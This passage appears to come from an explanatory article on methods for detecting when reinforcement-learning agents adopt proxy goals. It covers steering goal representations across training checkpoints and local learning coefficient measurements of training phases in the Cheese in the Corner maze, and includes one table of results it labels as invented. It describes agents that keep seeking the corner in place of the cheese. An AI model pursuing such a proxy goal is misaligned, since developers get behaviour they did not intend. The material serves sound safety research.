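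A policy that follows the rule "go to whatever channel 55 marks" would be just as easy to redirect as one with a broad objective. The difference would appear only when the channel marked something other than cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem. If that agent has a channel tracking its target, editing the channel would probably redirect it too, but the edit would not show whether the channel responds to lines or to anything yellow. To find out, the tester would have to show the network new objects and see which ones the channel marks.

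The edited mouse sometimes ignored the false target, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignored real cheese. This matches the earlier finding that features of the maze help predict which destination the mouse chooses. Success in some mazes therefore does not show that one objective governs the network everywhere, and a tester needs to repeat the edit in each kind of situation and report the results separately.

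### Dating a change during training

A tester could repeat the edit at successive checkpoints to find out when a policy began to rely on a goal's location. At each checkpoint, they would find the channels that track the cheese and record how those channels change when the cheese moves from one square to another. They would then add this change, the steering vector, while the cheese was still on its old square, first at the checkpoint the vector came from and then at the others. They would also add random vectors of the same length to the same channels, to measure how often disturbance alone sends the mouse to the new square.

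Here are some invented results. Each percentage is the share of test mazes in which the mouse goes to the new square.

| Intervention | At 50 million steps | At 100 million steps | At 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from 50 million steps | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Vector from 100 million steps | 4% | 41% | 18% |
| Vector from 200 million steps | 3% | 22% | 63% |
| Random vector | 4% | 5% | 6% |
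| Really moving the cheese | 6% | 50% | 82% |

Between 50 and 100 million steps, the network began to use these channels to find the cheese. The figure for the vector from 100 million steps then fell from 41% to 18%, because the network had changed how it stored the cheese's location. A tester can draw the wrong conclusion from an old vector, just as from an old probe.

Part of the rise from 41% to 63% reflects better navigation. Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability also applies here, with the random vector's result as the baseline and the result of actually moving the cheese as the best achievable. It gives (41 − 5)/(50 − 5) = 0.80 at 100 million steps and (63 − 6)/(82 − 6) = 0.75 at 200 million. The edit reproduced about the same share of the cheese's influence at both checkpoints.

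No published study appears to have steered a reinforcement-learning agent by editing its goal representation at successive checkpoints. The closest work concerns emotions and factual knowledge in language models during pre-training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed a new steering vector at each checkpoint of the model CrystalCoder, after briefly training each checkpoint to hold a conversation. The vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted. Steering may likewise start to work on a policy's goal some time after the goal has begun to influence behaviour, so this method could date the goal's influence too late.

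It is uncertain how sharp that rise was. ChatGPT rated the anger in each answer, using the final model's steered answer as the example of a full score. This may have favoured checkpoints that wrote in a similar style. She and colleagues also used the same steering strength throughout. If activations grow or shrink during training, one strength can be too weak at some checkpoints and disruptive at others. A tester should try several strengths at each checkpoint, choose one using a separate set of levels, and do the same for the random vectors.

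Vectors from early checkpoints may also be noisier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors computed from small samples with those computed from 500 examples. The small-sample vectors needed fewer examples to settle on a stable direction when the behaviour was easier to steer. With a fixed number of examples, an early checkpoint's vector might therefore fail to steer behaviour because it is mostly noise, even if the network already uses the representation. The tester can check for this by computing each vector twice, from separate halves of the examples, and adding more examples until the two agree.

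## Measuring stages of training with the local learning coefficient

Unlike moving the cheese, fitting a probe or editing a channel, measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require a guess about what a policy might be following. The LLC measures how complex a trained solution is, based on how far a network's parameters can shift before performance suffers. A jump in complexity between two checkpoints suggests that the network has started to solve its task differently, even if nobody yet knows what changed.

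### Counting the nearby parameters that do equally well

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, w. If its regret is w², then keeping regret below a small tolerance ε means keeping w between −√ε and √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes this range 10 times narrower. If its regret is w⁴, the range runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the same change in ε makes it only about 3.2 times narrower. If w has no effect on regret, the range doesn't shrink at all.

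With many parameters, the range becomes a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose regret is within ε of the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. In the three examples, λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Some solutions need an extra factor involving log ε, which makes little difference here.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets the LLC, written λ, as the number of extra bits of precision it takes to halve an already small error. If λ is 10, halving the error tolerance shrinks the volume of nearby parameter settings that meet it by a factor of about 2^10, or 1,024. A low LLC means many nearby settings do equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that few details have to be right.

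In classical statistical models, where every parameter has its own effect, λ is always half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many parameter changes cancel out or have no effect, so λ can be far lower, and two solutions in the same network can have different values. "Always move right" might need little more than a high output for "right", so the parameters that process the picture would be free to vary. "Go to the object" also depends on the parameters that locate the object, so its LLC should be higher.

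### When a simple policy with more regret has the advantage

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set of parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

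Elliott and colleagues extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. Their data are trajectories, each a record of what happened in one episode. After n trajectories, the posterior probability of a parameter setting w is proportional to

φ(w) × exp(−n × G_n(w)),

where φ(w) is its probability before any data and G_n(w) is its regret as estimated from the trajectories. Adding up this quantity over the region around a policy gives the region's total weight. The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of that total, so a region with lower free energy has a higher probability. For large n,

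F ≈ nG + λ log n,

where G is the estimated regret of the policy at the centre of the region and λ is its LLC.

Both terms follow from a rough argument. Settings whose regret exceeds the policy's by much more than 1/n add little to the region's total weight, because each extra 1/n of regret divides their weight by about 2.7. The settings within 1/n occupy a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about exp(−nG). The total is therefore about exp(−nG) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nG + λ log n. The first term penalises regret and the second penalises complexity. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of φ.

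Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has less regret. Let δG be the simple policy's extra regret and δλ the complex policy's extra LLC. The simple policy's free energy minus the complex policy's is

n × δG − δλ × log n.

The simple policy has the higher probability while this difference is negative, which holds until n/log n reaches δλ/δG. With enough data, the complex policy becomes more probable because n grows faster than log n.

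For example, the first two phases in the cheese experiment described below had average LLC estimates of 28.42 and 126.17, so δλ = 97.75. Suppose, for illustration, that δG = 0.05. The threshold is then n/log n = 97.75/0.05 = 1,955, or n ≈ 19,300. At 10,000 trajectories, higher regret adds 500 to the simple policy's free energy relative to the complex policy's, while lower complexity subtracts about 900. At 40,000, the figures are 2,000 and about 1,040. The change near the threshold is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 20,000 trajectories, the complex policy is already tens of trillions of times as probable as the simple one.

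The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment that allows an optimal policy, but in a random environment a lucky episode could break it. For a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, as in early phases of training, the researchers also have to check a condition on how much the regret estimates vary.

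### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by disturbing the parameters and measuring how much performance suffers. For a reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the procedure is as follows:

1. Copy the checkpoint.
2. Nudge the copy's parameters in a direction that lowers regret, pull them slightly back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise.
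3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the copy's regret over the rest.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's own regret and multiply by nβ.

The sampling method in step 2 is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The number β sets how strongly the sampler favours low regret, and only the product nβ matters in practice. The estimate is therefore

λ ≈ nβ × (average regret of the disturbed copies − regret of the checkpoint).

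The one-parameter examples show why this works. If regret is w² and the sampler visits w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average regret is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct LLC. If regret is w⁴ instead, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

Elliott and colleagues ran five such chains per checkpoint, each with 6,000 steps and 4,800 levels per step. They set nβ to 1,000, the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint to 200 and the step size to 0.000001. They used a variant of the sampler that adapts the step size for each parameter.

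Poor settings can make the sampler fail in three ways. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak and the emphasis on regret too strong, the sampler goes on training the policy and finds better parameters than the checkpoint's. If the pull is weak, the emphasis on regret is low and the steps are large, the sampler drifts so far that the policy becomes no better than a generic one. If the pull is strong and the emphasis on regret is low, the copies hardly differ from the checkpoint and noise dominates the measurement. Each chain took about an hour on one graphics processor, so measuring one checkpoint took five hours, compared with three for a whole training run.

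Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the exact LLC is known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for other networks, so the researchers recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context. When they trained the image classifier ResNet18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its LLC was lower, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Changing the learning rate partway through a run might therefore shift the LLC without any change in the network's goal, though Elliott and colleagues kept their learning rate constant.

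### Origins in supervised learning

Researchers first tracked the LLC through training in networks that learn to predict. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. Its parameters form polygons, and the researchers calculated the LLC exactly for some of them. A hexagon has a higher LLC than a pentagon (8.5 versus 7) and a lower loss (0.048 versus 0.069). During training, the loss fell in steps as the estimated LLC rose in steps, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured the LLC of a small language model and divided its training into five stages at the points where the LLC levelled off. In the first four, the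 model learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences, then the two halves of a mechanism for continuing patterns that appear earlier in the text. They found no significant change in the fifth. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the tradeoff between loss and complexity to explain why some networks adopt one strategy and later switch to another.

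### The mouse's three phases

Elliott and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would also proceed in stages, with regret falling and the LLC rising at each transition. They tested this on an open version of Cheese in the Corner, an 11-by-11 grid without inner walls. The mouse and cheese can be placed in only 14,520 ways, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplied it by a discount factor γ of 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99.

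They mixed two kinds of level throughout training. In each episode, they placed the cheese anywhere on the grid with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. The mouse started on a random square. Their main setting was α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner in about 40% of episodes, though the caption for the run they illustrate gives the figure as about a third.

Most runs in this setting followed the sequence described earlier, in three phases, or stretches of roughly constant behaviour. In phase 1, the mouse moved up or left at random. In phase 2, it took a shortest route to the corner, choosing one that went through the cheese if possible. In phase 3, it took a shortest route to the cheese.

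Phase 1 is a plain heuristic. Phase 2 is harder to classify, because the cheese affects the mouse's route but not its destination. The mouse gets the cheese if the cheese lies directly above the starting square, directly to its left, or anywhere in between, as it does in about 29% of random placements. If the cheese is to the right of the mouse or below it, the mouse goes to the corner without getting the cheese.

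The researchers identified the phases from behaviour alone. A policy gives four action probabilities for each of the 14,520 situations, so they treated it as a point in a space with 58,080 dimensions. Each phase is the set of points that fit its description. They counted a checkpoint as in a phase if its distance from the nearest point in that set was less than 15% of the maximum possible distance. With a threshold above 16%, they would have detected phase 2 too early, and with one below 5%, they would have detected no phases. Between 8% and 16%, the estimated time from phase 2 to phase 3 changed by no more than about 25%, but the estimated time from phase 1 to phase 2 changed by up to 43%.

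They then estimated the LLC in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | Destination | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Corner, by way of the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

As predicted, the LLC rose rapidly at each change of phase while regret fell. The researchers had chosen these values of α and γ because they produced the largest share of runs with two changes of phase. All three phases were detected in 23 of the 25 runs. The average LLCs of the phases are far apart, but estimates within each phase vary widely. An estimate of 220 is two standard deviations above the mean for phase 2 and about 1.3 below the mean for phase 3. A tester therefore can't identify a phase from one estimate and needs to look for a rise within a run.

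### Why a phase can go missing

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of α and γ. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they never detected phase 2. The mouse went directly from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, some but not all runs skipped phase 2.

The free energy formula allows for this. Take the average LLCs from the table and suppose that phase 2 has 0.05 less regret than phase 1, and phase 3 has 0.2 less than phase 2. Phase 2 would have lower free energy than phase 1 once n/log n passed 1,955. But phase 3 has an LLC about 300 higher than phase 1 and 0.25 less regret, so its free energy would fall below phase 1's at about 1,200 (300/0.25), and phase 2 would never have the lowest free energy. If phase 3 had only 0.05 less regret than phase 2, its free energy would not fall below phase 2's until 4,050, so phase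 2 would have the lowest free energy between 1,955 and 4,050.

Phase 2 should therefore be more likely to disappear when it is only slightly better than phase 1 or much worse than phase 3. Raising γ means delayed reward is discounted less, so the mouse gains less by replacing its random walk to the corner with a direct route. Raising α puts the cheese away from the corner more often, which makes phase 2 worse relative to phase 3. Both effects fit the combinations in which phase 2 was absent.

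The timing of the first change fits less well. Elliott and colleagues reason that a higher α should increase the incentive to leave phase 1, since the mouse then misses the cheese more often. But the formula they fitted to the runs that reached phase 2 points the other way:

updates before phase 2 ≈ −180.2 + 687.9 × α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.98, this gives about 850 updates for α = 0.4 and 990 for α = 0.6. The fit's errors are at most about 9%, so the delay is unlikely to be noise. Knowing the difference in incentives is evidently not enough to predict how long gradient descent takes to respond to it.

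### Could the rise just reflect lower regret?

The estimator multiplies the rise in regret by 1,000, so the average estimates for the three phases mean that disturbing the parameters raised regret by about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.33. Regret is highest when the mouse never reaches the cheese, so a policy that already misses the cheese often has less room to get worse. The steps in the LLC might therefore be partly an arithmetical consequence of the steps in regret.

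In the most extreme case, disturbance would make every policy equally useless. The estimate would then be 1,000 times the difference between the useless policy's regret and the checkpoint's, so plotting it against the checkpoint's regret would give a straight line. Elliott and colleagues tested for a straight line using the average values in each phase, and rejected it across the 23 runs with all three phases (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out the extreme case but not a curved relationship in which lower regret still raises the estimate.

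Better evidence comes from the last phase, where the LLC gradually fell while regret hardly changed. Regret alone can't explain that fall, and neither can the overall size of the parameters, which grew steadily throughout training.

### Complexity does not reveal the goal

The LLC measures complexity, so a tester can't use it to identify what a policy is pursuing. A mouse that seeks the top-left corner and one that seeks the top-right corner in mirror-image levels would be following equally complex rules. Elliott and colleagues knew from the phase 2 mouse's actions that it was heading for the top left.

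A fall in the LLC is especially hard to interpret. Elliott and colleagues attribute the decline in phase 3 to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues studied a network that learned to predict numbers from examples, and found that a large fall coincided with worse performance on unusually large inputs, although performance on typical inputs kept improving. A tester who saw only the LLC couldn't distinguish a harmless simplification from a change that would affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Hoogland and colleagues note that current theories of how networks develop mostly describe rises in complexity and don't account for these falls.

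A rise in the local learning coefficient also doesn't mean that a narrow rule has given way to a broader one. Carroll and colleagues trained networks to predict the next answer in a series of example pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. The training data contained a fixed number of different rules. A network could either work out the rule from the examples, which would also succeed with rules it had never seen, or memorise the training rules and decide which one applied. For intermediate numbers of rules, the networks first approached the general method and then shifted towards memorising, so they got worse at new rules.

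The researchers explain this by the same tradeoff. The general method is simpler, but memorising is more accurate on the training data. They report that their LLC estimates support this explanation. These networks became more complex as they moved from a general method to a specialised one. A policy that first sought the cheese and later memorised the best routes through its training mazes could produce the same stepwise rise in the LLC as the mouse on the grid.

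Whether a model learns narrow rules or a broad objective first depends on which is simpler in its particular environment. Elliott and colleagues suggest that across many varied tasks, acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task. A model could then learn the broad objective before the narrow rules. The informal arguments that narrow rules come first depend on those rules being easier to learn, and the LLC offers a way to check whether they are.

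### When training never separates the goals

If the cheese is always in the corner, phases 2 and 3 have the same regret, so δG is zero and the threshold for leaving phase 2 is infinite. The simpler policy has lower free energy however long training lasts. Agents trained this way do keep seeking the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. An agent can therefore keep a proxy goal while its regret curve is flat and its LLC is steady.

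If the cheese is occasionally elsewhere, δG is proportional to α. Making such levels 100 times rarer makes δG 100 times smaller and raises the threshold for n/log n by a factor of 100, provided the LLCs stay about the same. This fits the results for Cheese on a Dish, where extra training helped less as distinguishing levels became rarer.

One experiment by Elliott and colleagues offers tentative evidence that the LLC can detect a change that doesn't show in performance on ordinary levels. They estimated the LLC of agents trained on the mixture, using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. At the change from phase 2 to phase 3, the estimate often spiked or began to rise or fall at a different rate. This is possible because the LLC depends on how the policy responds to changes in its parameters as well as on how it performs, and two policies that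 both go straight to the corner can rely on different parameters.

If this result held up, a tester might detect a change of goal without having built the levels that expose it. But the estimates varied much more than those from the full mixture, both within phases and between runs. The researchers also knew when the phases changed, which makes it easy to read meaning into a spike. A fairer test would set a rule for what counts as a signal, apply it without knowing the phases, and count the false alarms. The training mixture included levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the experiment doesn't show that the LLC can detect changes in how a policy would act in situations absent from training.

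### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theorem concerns a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. A posterior covers all parameter settings at once, so its probability can move from one region to another without passing through the settings in between. Gradient descent makes small changes to a single setting, and it can remain at a worse policy because the slope there is too shallow or no easy path leads to the better one.

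Chen and colleagues propose that a sudden change during gradient descent corresponds to a change in the posterior. Elliott and colleagues use this idea to make testable predictions, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out the precise relationship between the two processes.

The theory's n doesn't count training steps, so the researchers match the two processes as closely as they can by setting n to the number of trajectories used in training so far. Each update used a batch of 9,600 trajectories, so the 19,300 in the worked example would amount to about two updates.

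Taking the formula literally would be badly misleading for the second change of phase. With α = 0.6, a phase 2 mouse misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, so its regret is around 0.4 higher than in phase 3, or slightly less after discounting. With an LLC difference of 202.5, the formula gives a threshold of only four or five thousand trajectories, which is less than a single update. Yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse still wasn't going straight to the cheese after 2,000 updates and about 19 million trajectories. The formula can explain the order of the phases, and perhaps which ones don't appear, but it can't predict when they change.

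The estimates depend on further approximations. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers regret, but researchers apply the estimator to checkpoints throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates at such checkpoints by pulling the sampler strongly towards each checkpoint's parameters. A sampler with a fixed step size also only approximates the posterior, with an error of unknown size. Hoogland and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that changes in the LLC are causally connected to changes in a network's structure and behaviour.

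Elliott and colleagues' grid would allow a stricter test. Because they can calculate regret exactly, they could estimate the LLC of each phase in a few runs, predict which new values of α and γ will make phase 2 disappear, and then train agents at the new values to check. A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence than a stepwise rise in the LLC, since many measures of complexity might rise as a policy improves.

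### Locating a change inside the network

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. Elliott and colleagues describe a 2025 refinement by Wang and colleagues that measures the LLC for some of the parameters by disturbing only those and holding the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues used these refined LLCs on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to detect when attention heads took on different roles. Attention heads are the components that pass information between positions in a text.

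A two-parameter example shows how this can help. If regret is w₁² + w₂⁴, the LLC is 3/4. Disturbing only w₁ gives 1/2, and disturbing only w₂ gives 1/4. Suppose that at a later checkpoint regret is w₁² + w₂². The full LLC has risen to 1. The value for w₁ is still 1/2, but the value for w₂ has risen to 1/2, so the change took place in the part of the network that contains w₂.

In the cheese experiment, a researcher could estimate a refined LLC for each layer at checkpoints before and after the change from phase 2 to phase 3. A layer whose LLC rose much more than the others' would be a sensible place to fit a probe for the cheese's position or to try steering. The rise would not show that the layer represents the cheese, since any change that made the layer's parameters matter more could also raise its LLC.

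Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, connect parts of a network to parts of its training data. Elliott and colleagues describe them as the change in a refined LLC when the data distribution shifts very slightly. On the grid, a researcher could hold a checkpoint's parameters fixed and estimate each layer's LLC with α at 0.60 and again at 0.62. If one layer's estimate rose by 3, its susceptibility to α would be about 3/0.02 = 150. A high value would indicate that the importance of the layer's parameters depends strongly on how often the cheese is away from the corner. The shift in α has to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the sampling noise, which is greater in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

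Researchers could vary the reward instead of the cheese's position, for example by adding a small reward for reaching the corner, and see which layers' estimates change. This resembles a goal swap, except that the policy never acts on the new reward and researchers measure only how sensitive its parameters are.

Elliott and colleagues also propose using susceptibilities to choose training levels that favour the behaviour developers want. All of this work so far comes from supervised learning. Elliott and colleagues argue that their theorem makes the same techniques available for reinforcement learning, but they have not yet measured a refined LLC or a susceptibility in an agent.
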